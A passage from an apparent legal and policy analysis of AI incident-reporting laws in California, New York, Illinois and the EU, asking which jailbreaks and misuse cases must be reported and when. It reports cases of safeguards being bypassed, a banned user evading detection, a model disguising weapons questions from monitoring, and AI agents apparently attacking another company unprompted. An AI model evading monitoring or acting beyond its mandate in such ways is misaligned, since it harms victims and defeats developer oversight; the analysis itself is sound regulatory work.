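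Arnold and Llerena's proposal would go further by extending reporting to events that reveal unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or failures of safety and security. A serious jailbreak could qualify as a safety failure even if it injured no one. They also want the laws to focus more on unreleased models, which were the source of the Hugging Face attack but are not the models customers misuse.

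None of these ideas is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting", and members can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Wiener has won a seat in Congress, so he will not be there to sponsor one. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. If the case includes a claim that the company failed to report an incident, a court may have to interpret SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident before the Legislature changes it.

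*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that, for now, companies largely decide for themselves what to report after a breakout. In October, however, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defense official in charge of designing a process for doing so, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). "Incidents involving their models" could include a serious jailbreak, but a task force's statement does not have the force of a statute. Three federal agencies published more detailed practices that month, but these are voluntary and seem aimed at incidents during training.

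## When the reporting clock starts

When a jailbreak leads to a critical safety incident, the developer must report the incident within a limited time of learning about it. The developer may learn of it long after the jailbreak and, in some misuse cases, long after the first injuries.

| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary report | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
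| RAISE Act, ordinary report | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | The New York office |
| Both laws, urgent disclosure | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

California's enacted text gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section doesn't define "discovering", and Cal OES's reporting page has no guidance on the word. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarized the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", which would mean a developer could miss it before hearing of any harm. The summary doesn't change the deadline in the enacted text.

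New York's law, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), has two triggers, one based on the developer reaching a conclusion and the other on the facts it has learned. The governor's announcement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, mentions only the first, so a company relying on the announcement might think it could finish its investigation before the clock started. The National Law Review warns developers against this assumption.

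New York's two triggers can produce different deadlines if a developer learns enough for a reasonable belief on one day and makes a formal determination two days later. Counting from the earlier day fits better with the finding, in the New York State Senate's text of the act, that timely reports keep public authorities "promptly informed". The developer could argue that the word "or" lets it count from the later day, but it would then decide for itself when the clock started, and the reasonable-belief trigger would matter only to a company that never made a determination.

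The developer must make the 24-hour disclosure to an authority appropriate to the incident, which need not be the state office. The developer probably still owes the ordinary report too, since the state office would have nothing to review if only the local police were told. However, both laws make the ordinary report "subject to" the 24-hour duty, which could mean that the 24-hour disclosure replaces it.

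The urgent disclosure must also be "as required by law", which probably means only that the developer must follow any other rules about whom to notify. If the phrase limited the duty to cases where another law already required disclosure, the 24-hour rule would add almost nothing.

### Why misuse is hard to discover

A developer can read a jailbroken conversation about making a poison but can't see whether the user made the poison. A hospital that treats the user's victims has no reason to connect their injuries with an AI model, and the police may not make the connection until months later.

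Outsiders were the first to find the damage in both the theft of Mexican government records and the July break-in at Hugging Face.

A developer that finds a jailbreak by reading a dangerous conversation has not yet discovered a critical safety incident. For category 2, it must also learn that harm followed and that its model contributed. On the strict reading, an attack that injures people without doing much property damage qualifies only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. If victims fall ill over several days, the clock may start well after the attack. On the broad reading, the first injury could be enough to start it.

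### Whether a developer can avoid discovering an incident

A developer that sees signs of a critical safety incident may not yet have discovered one. If SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs only from discovery, the developer could delay it by not investigating.

Neither state's reporting section requires a developer to investigate a suspicious account, and neither adds the words "or should have discovered". On the plain text, a company that bans a user and never checks what he did next seems to have discovered nothing. Given the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally, a California court could stretch "discovering" to cover deliberate ignorance, but stretching it to cover a company that was merely incurious would be harder.

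New York's reasonable-belief trigger is stricter, but only once a developer has learned the facts, and the act does not require it to look for them. A developer that receives a detailed letter from the police can't keep the clock from starting by leaving it with a junior employee and declining to draw a conclusion. Neither reporting section specifies which employee has to know. The law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so an abuse analyst's knowledge would probably count even before the legal department heard anything.

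The best check on a large developer is its own published framework. Under the New York State Senate's text, the framework must describe in detail how the company handles "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". California's requirement should be the same, because Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required frameworks as identical. A large developer whose framework promised to follow up serious misuse would therefore risk a penalty if it stopped doing so.

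Members of the public may also report incidents to either office, and in New York they can report an incident they only suspect, according to WRFA. An official who followed up on such a report would probably give the developer the facts that start the clock. In California, employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents have whistleblower protection, as Johnson noted, so a manager who ordered them not to look for incidents would be taking a risk.

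The National Law Review advises developers to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report. These records would help a company prove that it reported on time, but they would also show an attorney general the length of any delay, so some companies may be tempted to write less down.

### An invented attack, day by day

In this hypothetical, a user jailbreaks a frontier model and gets expert-level help with a chemical weapon. No exclusion applies, and both laws are in force.

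| Date in 2027 | What happens | Does a clock start? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The developer's monitoring flags the account | No, because the developer knows of no harm |
| Wednesday 3 February | The developer bans the account | No |
| Wednesday 10 February, 14:00 | A health agency reports 60 people seriously injured, and the developer finds that the account's records match the attack | Probably |
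| Friday 12 February | The developer's investigators confirm the link | Yes, if the clock has not already started |

The deadlines depend on whether the clock started with the match on Wednesday or the confirmation on Friday.

| Duty | Counting from the match | Counting from the confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent disclosure, if danger continues | Thursday 11 February, 14:00 | Saturday 13 February |
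| New York's ordinary report | Saturday 13 February, 14:00 | Monday 15 February |
| California's ordinary report | Thursday 25 February | Saturday 27 February |

In New York, when the clock starts depends on how closely the user's records match what happened. If the user had asked about an unusual chemical and named the building where people later fell ill, the developer would have a reasonable belief by Wednesday afternoon. If the records showed only an interest in poisons, the developer might need Friday's confirmation. A reasonable belief requires less than proof, so a developer that found a close match would be unwise to wait.

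California's wording leaves more room for argument. The clock seems to start on Wednesday if the match was close, since the investigators only confirmed what the company had already found. The developer could respond that it had only a strong suspicion on Wednesday and discovered the incident when its investigators confirmed it. It could also argue that "discovering" must require more certainty than a reasonable belief, because New York's drafters could have copied California's text but wrote separate words for a reasonable belief. But New York passed its law later, so it is poor evidence of what California's legislators meant. The two-day difference would rarely matter in a 15-day period.

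New York's deadline will probably determine when a developer first reports the incident to a state. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls the 72-hour rule a "marked departure" from California's. If both clocks started with the match, New York would receive its report at least 12 days before California's deadline. The New York office may share reports with other government bodies, so Cal OES might see the New York report before California's was due. A developer that had told New York it believed an incident had occurred would find it hard to claim to California that it had not discovered one.

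Two of the dates fall on a Saturday, and neither reporting section extends a deadline that ends on a weekend. Other state law on counting time might, but a developer would be safer filing by the Saturday. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline that the governor's experts proposed in November, and the clock started with the match, the report would be due on Friday at 14:00, a day before New York's.

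The 24-hour duty applies only if the incident still poses an imminent risk. If the account's records also mention a second target, the developer would have to tell an appropriate authority by Thursday at 14:00, a day before its own investigators finish. The health agency already knows about the injuries but may not know about the second target, so prompt disclosure would still be useful. Telling the agency might satisfy the 24-hour duty if it is an appropriate authority for a chemical attack, but the police would be a safer choice.

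### Threats that come before any harm

The same rule is much less useful between 1 and 9 February. Suppose the developer's staff read the conversations on 2 February and conclude that the user is about to release the chemical. The 24-hour rule about imminent death probably still doesn't apply, because the developer must discover that "a critical safety incident" poses the risk, and category 2 has no incident until some harm has occurred.

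Summaries often describe the rule as broader than it is. Johnson, for example, described a 24-hour deadline for any risk that a company thinks could soon kill or injure someone. That version would cover the user on 2 February.

In a category 4 case, the 24-hour rule can apply before anyone is hurt, for example when a user has the model disguise his weapons questions from the developer's monitoring. If that disguise were a critical safety incident, the developer would have to warn an authority within 24 hours of discovering that the incident posed an imminent danger. It would be odd for the duty to warn to depend on whether the would-be attacker had asked the model to disguise his questions.

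The requirement of harm makes it difficult for a regulator to close the gap by treating the preparations as part of an incident already under way. Legislators could close it more directly by extending the 24-hour duty to credible threats of a catastrophe, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Months before a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI had to decide whether to warn the police about a user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

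OpenAI's monitoring had flagged her ChatGPT account the year before for conversations that described violent scenarios. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Staff discussed telling the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that the company decided the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI also argued that too many referrals can raise privacy concerns and cause distress, for instance when police arrive at someone's home unannounced.

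After the ban, she got around OpenAI's system for stopping banned users from returning and used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it discovered the second account only after the police had named her, and that it then gave the information to the police (Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*).

No publicly known jailbreak led to OpenAI's 2025 ban. The shooter's return with a new account was not a jailbreak either, because it evaded the ban without changing what the model would do. But the conversations on the second account may have involved a jailbreak, because the magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that the shooter had got past some of ChatGPT's refusals and received tactical advice about mass killings.

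The magazine's journalist told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed significant portions of the chat history. But his article did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on it, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). According to Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026), another media report in November alleged that ChatGPT had also given advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories. These allegations remain unproven, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account.

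SB 53 probably did not require a report of the shooting, although the law had been in force for almost six weeks. The shooter used guns, so any advice ChatGPT gave her did not help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and no model committed the murders on its own. The attack therefore falls outside category 2 on either reading. Mother Jones also alleges that ChatGPT helped the shooter avoid its safeguards, which might suggest category 4. But that category requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and one person's gun attack is poor evidence of that risk as the laws narrowly define it.

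The first account involved no critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty would not have applied to it even if SB 53 had been in force in 2025. OpenAI made the decision under its own policy, which was in one respect wider than the two laws because it covered a threat from a user who had not yet hurt anyone.

Extending the statutory rule to threats might not have changed the outcome. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and a danger eight months away is hardly imminent in the usual sense. The law would also have to be much broader to cover planned shootings, which usually fall far below the catastrophic threshold. Vennavally-Rao reports that OpenAI has since said it would refer the first account to the police under its revised policy if it discovered the account today. The change suggests that a company's way of judging threats can matter as much as its reporting deadline.

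A developer that doesn't report misuse may still face legal action outside these two laws. The government of British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as are survivors and witnesses, according to The Canadian Press.

### Amended reports and penalties

Both laws let a developer file an amended report if it learns more, which makes New York's short deadline more reasonable. In the invented attack, the developer could report on 13 February that records from a banned account appeared to match the poisoning, and later correct the number of people injured or add a second account. If the match turned out to be a coincidence, the developer could report that too.

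Under each section, a developer "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so a company could meet its deadline with a first report that has little detail and never send the office what its investigation found. The New York office could try to fix this by rule, because the act lists "post-critical safety incident information" among the additional reporting requirements the office may consider.

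In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as required faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also depending on severity. A late report is probably a failure to report "as required", although a court might treat a report that was one day late as much less serious than no report.

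Neither law adds a daily penalty for a late incident report. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day applies to developers that fail to file or correct their disclosure statements. The penalty provisions therefore give a developer that has already missed the incident-report deadline only a modest reason to file quickly.

The maximum penalties are also small for the companies that can incur them. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that and a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6%. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from victims might worry such a company more.

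These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown. A smaller developer that concealed the hypothetical attack would have broken both laws, but neither attorney general could fine it under these provisions.

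## Definitions that count a failed safeguard

Legislators in California and New York have each passed a bill that would have made developers report some failed safeguards before anyone was hurt. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and S 8828 replaced New York's, the 2025 text of the RAISE Act. The current laws in both states mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, and Illinois later copied their narrow definition. European Union law also requires harm, but a single death or serious injury can be enough.

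### The two earlier American definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four means:

1. The model acts on its own, "other than at the request of a user".
2. Someone steals, maliciously uses or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights escape or get out by accident.
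3. There is a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", including controls on modifying the model.
4. Someone makes unauthorized use of the model "to cause or materially enable critical harm".

The 2025 RAISE text had a very similar list, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The third item covered the critical failure of "any" technical or administrative controls, so the failure of one safeguard among several could have been enough. The fourth covered "unauthorized use of a frontier model", whatever the user's aim. But a listed event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A critical harm that had already happened counted without further conditions.

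"Critical harm" was both bills' term for a catastrophe. It differed from the present laws' "catastrophic risk" in ways that matter for misuse.

| | SB 1047 | 2025 RAISE text | Present laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and other crimes | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
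| Weapons | Creation or use of a weapon | Creation or use of a weapon | Expert-level help with a weapon |
| Human role in a model's crimes | "Limited" oversight | "No meaningful" intervention | "No meaningful" oversight |
| Exclusion for public information | Yes, but the source could be a less powerful AI model | None | Yes, but the source cannot be another foundation model |

SB 1047 also counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in which the model only gave a person precise instructions, so an attack could have qualified as a critical harm even if a hacker directed every step.

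Both bills gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, counting from when they learned of it or had enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. New York's present law keeps SB 1047's deadline and, in almost the same words, its reasonable-belief trigger, but not its definition of an incident.

### Which jailbreaks would have qualified

A jailbreak defeats technical controls such as refusal training and classifiers. It also usually breaks the developer's terms, which makes it unauthorized use in the ordinary sense. The New York list alone would therefore have covered the pupil who tricked a mathematics tutor into giving an answer. The condition about critical harm would have excluded him, because a homework answer is not evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely.

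If a model had given a user real help with a chemical weapon, the incident would clearly have been reportable under New York's bill, and probably under California's SB 1047 too. SB 1047's phrase "to cause" can describe what the user is trying to do, in which case nobody had to be hurt. On that reading, a plot that ended in an arrest would have been reportable under both bills.

It is harder to say whether a tester's discovery of a jailbreak counts, and the two bills differ on this. SB 1047 required the incident to increase the risk. The flaw existed before the tester found it, and telling only the developer probably makes an attack less likely, though publishing the technique could increase the risk. New York's text required only evidence of an increased risk. A universal jailbreak for weapons help could be such evidence if the model was capable of giving dangerous help.

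Even in New York, the developer could have disputed the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, which category 4 also leaves undefined. A company that had always assumed its refusals would fail could say it had learned nothing new from the finding. Some findings would also have led to factual disputes. Anthropic said of the Fable 5 bypass that weaker models could do the same work, which would have been a good argument that the risk had not changed.

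The word "critical" was also open to interpretation. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the hackers got past Claude's refusal training, but Anthropic's monitoring caught them later. If SB 1047 meant that a developer's controls had to fail as a whole, Anthropic might not have had to report the campaign, because its monitoring worked. That argument would have been weaker in New York because of the word "any".

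The campaign would probably have met the rest of New York's test, which required only evidence that a critical harm had become more likely. People approved the attack's main steps, so the attack itself may not have lacked meaningful human intervention, but a model doing most of the tactical work of a break-in is fairly good evidence that unsupervised attacks are getting closer. Anthropic could have cited Claude's invented results as evidence against this. The operators' brief approvals fit SB 1047's term "limited" oversight well, though the company could have replied that spying falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

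Both bills also dealt more directly with safeguards removed by fine-tuning. Both lists mention controls on modifying a model, and a customer who tricks a developer's fine-tuning service into removing a model's refusals has defeated those controls. However, SB 1047 limited the reporting duty to versions the developer controlled, so a developer would not have had to report that someone had downloaded a model's published weights and removed its refusals.

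The first item on both lists supports State Senator Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack another company. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of a critical harm.

### A limit on misuse in the 2025 New York text

The 2025 RAISE text was in one respect narrower than the law that replaced it. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as the result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

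Someone who jailbreaks a model and then hurts people is such an actor. Under that test, a developer that reported the attack would have nearly conceded that better safeguards could have stopped it, which would have been a strong reason not to report. The current laws have no such test.

Legislators narrowed New York's bill before passing it. An earlier print, S 6953-A, posted by the New York State Senate, counted harm by another person if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". That print also referred to "limited human intervention", which would have fitted GTG-1002 better than the phrase that replaced it, "no meaningful human intervention".

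### Why the wording disappeared

No governor or legislator appears to have explained publicly why the reference to failed controls was dropped. In California, the veto ended all of SB 1047, not just its incident definition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee did note that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, would not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. This suggests that supporters wanted SB 53 to look less demanding than SB 1047, but it doesn't explain the change to the incident definition.

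Industry's objections to SB 1047 were also mostly broader. Opponents argued that the bill's technical requirements and possible fines would stifle innovation and make the country less competitive, as Fortune (2024) reported shortly before the Assembly vote.

In New York, the two likely causes of the change are the industry's push for uniform state laws and Governor Hochul's complaint that the 2025 text was not specific enough. Her complaint was about the bill's obligations in general, but it fits a phrase like "critical failure", which the bill never defined. The push for uniformity seems the better explanation, because S 8828 replaced New York's whole definition with California's instead of clarifying it.

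Little in the New York State Senate's text of S 8828 suggests that legislators wanted to hear about fewer dangers. One of its findings calls timely incident reports "essential" and describes them as a way for the government to monitor advanced capabilities as they emerge. Misuse had also been part of the original case for the bill. A New York State Senate document promoting the 2025 text cited surveillance in China and scams from Cambodia as examples of what people had done with American models. Most such misuse would have fallen short of critical harm, so even the wider definition would have missed much of what the bill's sponsors had complained about.

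### Illinois follows the narrow model

Illinois could have chosen a different definition. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws. The GTG-1002 campaign and the theft of Mexican government records were already public, and the attack on Hugging Face came a few days later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in the state Senate on 19 May, defines a critical safety incident as California and New York do, with the same list of dangerous conduct and the same thresholds for a catastrophe. The final act may differ in detail, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. A jailbreak that is not reportable in California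 or New York is therefore unlikely to be reportable in Illinois.

The procedure is slightly stricter than New York's. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The amendment starts the 72-hour period only when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot argue that the period begins with its formal determination. Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the House, described the period as 72 hours from when incidents occur, according to Cities 92.9, a local radio station, but the amendment's wording gives developers more time. The state Senate Democratic caucus's announcement of the signing also mentions a 24-hour deadline (Illinois Senate Democrats).

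Under the Illinois amendment, a company that trained a frontier model is not the "frontier developer" of a modified version created by an unaffiliated person. If someone downloads a model, removes its refusals and uses it to hurt people, the original company would probably have no duty to report, and the person who modified the model would rarely have one either. California business groups sought a similar protection in SB 53 but did not get it.

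The start date for incident reporting is not entirely clear. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment delays safety frameworks and independent audits until 2028 and gives no later date for incident reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary could mean that reporting starts in 2028 too.

### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It probably covers more models than the state laws do, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the rules said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but warned that hundreds of models might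 soon pass the EU threshold.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Google and OpenAI agreed to it, but Meta refused, arguing that it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro reported. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. Separate draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a different duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems and doesn't seem to address Article 55.

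A serious incident is defined by its outcome, and the Code sets a deadline for each kind.

| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

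The deadlines start when the company learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code also requires companies to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. A developer that signed the Code therefore could not delay discovery by declining to investigate, which may be possible under SB 53.

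These rules would make many more misuse cases reportable because they have no list of dangerous conduct, no minimum number of victims and no exception for attacks that a person supervises closely. The theft of Mexican government records would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach if the duty applied to the model. A mass shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge could also count if a company had good reason to suspect that its model's advice contributed to the deaths.

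A bypass that hurts nobody is not a serious incident. The Code describes a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", and its incident-reporting commitment does not require a separate report of one. But a company may have to include near misses in its report on a later incident. Suppose a weakness in a model's safeguards lets forty users get forbidden answers without consequence, and then another user uses such an answer to hurt someone. The company must report any pattern it found in its monitoring that is reasonably connected to the incident, such as data on the first forty users.

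The reports are also much fuller than the "short and plain statement" that the American states ask for. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the user's inputs and "any failures or circumventions" of the safeguards, so the regulator should learn which safeguard failed and how.

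A report with that much detail is sensitive because it could contain a working jailbreak, and it may also worry a company's lawyers. Under the Code's opening principles, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### Three events compared

The table shows how each text would apply to the same three events, assuming that the text covers the model and no exclusion applies. The verdicts are inferences from the wording.

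| Event | SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | SB 1047 | 2025 RAISE text | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester finds a broad jailbreak that unlocks weapons help | No | Doubtful, unless the technique spreads | Probably | No |
| Hackers run a partly autonomous espionage campaign like GTG-1002 | Probably not | Arguable | Probably | Probably, within 5 days |
| A jailbroken model helps make a weapon that injures ten people | Only on the broad reading of category 2 | Probably | Probably | Yes, within 15 days if the injuries are serious |

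The European rules and the older American bills differ most in how they treat a jailbreak found by a tester. The bills based reporting on what an event revealed about future danger, so a discovery in a laboratory could matter as much as an attack. Reporting under the Code depends on what has already happened, so regulators would get a detailed account of the espionage campaign and the ten injuries, but no report of the jailbreak until somebody used it.

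The Code would also have changed the timing of reporting in the espionage case. If Anthropic recognized a serious breach on the first day, its initial report would have been due halfway through its ten-day investigation.

In the weapons case, the attacker's aim might have mattered under SB 1047. Ten injuries may not be "mass casualties", but using a model to try to cause mass casualties would fit the item on unauthorized use. In Europe, ten serious injuries are enough to meet the definition, whatever the attacker intended and however expert the advice was.

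### Whether the narrow wording is worth keeping

Supporters of narrow wording can argue that developers need to know what they must report. A company can count injured people, but it can't measure a "demonstrable" increase in the risk of a catastrophe. Two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak, and a court might take years to decide which was right.

The present definition is clear only in extreme cases, which weakens this argument. Whether a hacking campaign qualifies can depend on what counts as "meaningful" oversight, and whether ten injuries qualify depends on a disputed phrase. Legislators also kept a test much like the old one in category 4, where a model's deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". They were evidently willing to make developers judge an increase in risk when a model deceives them, and it is hard to see why the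 same judgment would be too vague when a user defeats their safeguards.

The European definition is fairly clear without being narrow. Deaths and serious injuries are easier to recognize than changes in risk, and the low threshold avoids most arguments over whether harm was catastrophic. The company still has to decide whether its model contributed and which breaches are "serious".

A better objection to the wide American wording is that it could produce too many reports. A company unsure whether a jailbreak was a "critical failure" would have had good reason to report it anyway, because the 2025 RAISE text set the maximum penalty for a first violation at ten times the present level. Companies could have filed many defensive reports about trivial jailbreaks. The present maximum would put less pressure on them to do so, but it also gives them less reason to report serious cases.

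State offices may not be able to handle many reports. The experts who led the European drafting wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office, while New York announced its first full-time hire for the RAISE Act only in September 2026. The Code lets a company use a single report for similar incidents that occur close together, which could help a small office. A state could also allow a single report for jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness.

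The main argument for wide wording is that it can give governments a warning in time to act. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from a research and advocacy group, argued that governments need to be alerted to critical safety incidents. Under the strict reading of category 2, they would be alerted to a weapon only after it had caused a catastrophe.

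In the hypothetical chemical attack of February 2027, if the developer's staff had read the user's conversations on 2 February and realized what he was planning, the 2025 RAISE text would have required a report by 5 February, five days before the attack. The report would have gone to the attorney general and to the state's homeland security division, which might have been able to stop him. Under the present law, no report would be due until after people were hurt, and the European deadline would also come too late.

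Getting a report on 5 February rather than after the attack is worth some unnecessary paperwork, even though a wide definition would not guarantee that the attack is prevented. The developer might not notice the conversations, the office might not read the report in time, and 72 hours is slow if an attack is a day away.

Legislators could get much of this benefit without reviving all of the older wording by dropping the harm requirement only where a user who appears to intend an attack has received expert-level help with a weapon. Such cases are probably rare enough for a small office to handle, and the developer would not have to estimate how much the risk had increased. The developer would still have to judge the user's intent and the quality of the help, and the change would not cover jailbreaks that only testers have used, or hacking.

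## What incident reports can show about safeguards

An early report might let the authorities stop one attack. Many reports together could show developers and regulators which safeguards fail and how often, but the two laws are poorly designed for that. Developers will probably file very few reports, the form has no question about what failed, and neither state has to pass lessons on to other developers.

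Learning from failures takes a feedback loop, which has five steps:

1. Someone notices that a safeguard has failed.
2. Someone records the cause.
3. Someone pools the case with similar ones.
4. The lessons go back to developers.
5. Developers change their safeguards and test them again.

In the earlier example of the school mathematics tutor, a teacher might notice that a pupil got an answer by asking for a story. The company records that refusal training failed when the request was for fiction. If three other companies have recorded the same failure, most tutors probably share the weakness, and every company that hears about it can retrain its model and test it with the same request. But if the first company records only that "a pupil got an answer", nobody can tell from the report which safeguard needs fixing.

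A developer can do much of this alone. After Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and measured how often it blocked the technique. A state office could also pool reports from different companies and share the lessons among them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers could use reported information to update their safety frameworks, emergency plans, internal audits and customer screening.

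### Where a report stops

| Step | What the two reporting sections require |
|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Nothing |
| Record the cause | A short description of the incident, which need not include the cause |
| Pool the cases | The state office reviews developers' reports and summarizes them once a year |
| Return the lessons to developers | Nothing |
| Change the safeguards and retest them | Nothing |

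Both states require the same four items in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model (Counsel Stack's copy of the California section). None of these is about safeguards. It would be useful for a developer to write that a user got past its refusal training and that its classifier missed the answers, but the text of the law seems to let it write only that a user obtained help with an attack. The European code, by contrast, requires a root-cause analysis and a list of corrective actions (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

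Either state could probably improve its reporting form by adding a question about which safeguard failed. The laws require a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, which reads like a minimum. It is less clear whether a developer would have to answer the question.

The office must review each developer's report, but neither reporting section explains what a review involves or gives the office power to demand records. If a report describes an incident vaguely, the office may have to rely on the developer to amend it. Ziosi and colleagues say that how incident information is sorted is among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Sorting reports by the safeguard that failed would be a good start, if developers supply that detail.

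Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or a rival developer cannot get one through a records request. In California, the attorney general or Cal OES may share reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The New York office may share them with other government bodies. Neither list includes developers. The exemptions only remove the public's right to demand a report, so an office might still be able to describe a lesson to developers without handing over the report, but neither reporting section requires it to.

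California's first yearly summary is due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official register. The governor also gets a copy. New York's yearly summaries start in 2028 and go to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees. According to the New York State Senate's text, they must also include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so they could discuss safeguards in general even in a year with no incidents.

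Both summaries must be "anonymized and aggregated", which is hard to do with very few reports. If one developer reports one incident, almost any detail could identify the company, so the office may decide it can publish little more than the count.

The think tank Brookings and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* both stress SB 53's aim of informing later policy, and sending the summaries to legislators fits that aim. But legislators deciding whether to require better safeguards would need to know which ones had failed, and they can't learn that from a count of incidents alone.

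California may have an indirect way to pass information from incident reports back to companies. Cal OES hosts the reporting portal on the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the center's statute, the center must warn government agencies and "nongovernmental partners" of cyberattacks. If a jailbroken model carried out a reportable attack, the center could warn other businesses. The warning would probably be more useful to possible victims than to other AI developers, and the duty to warn doesn't cover cases where a model helps someone with weapons.

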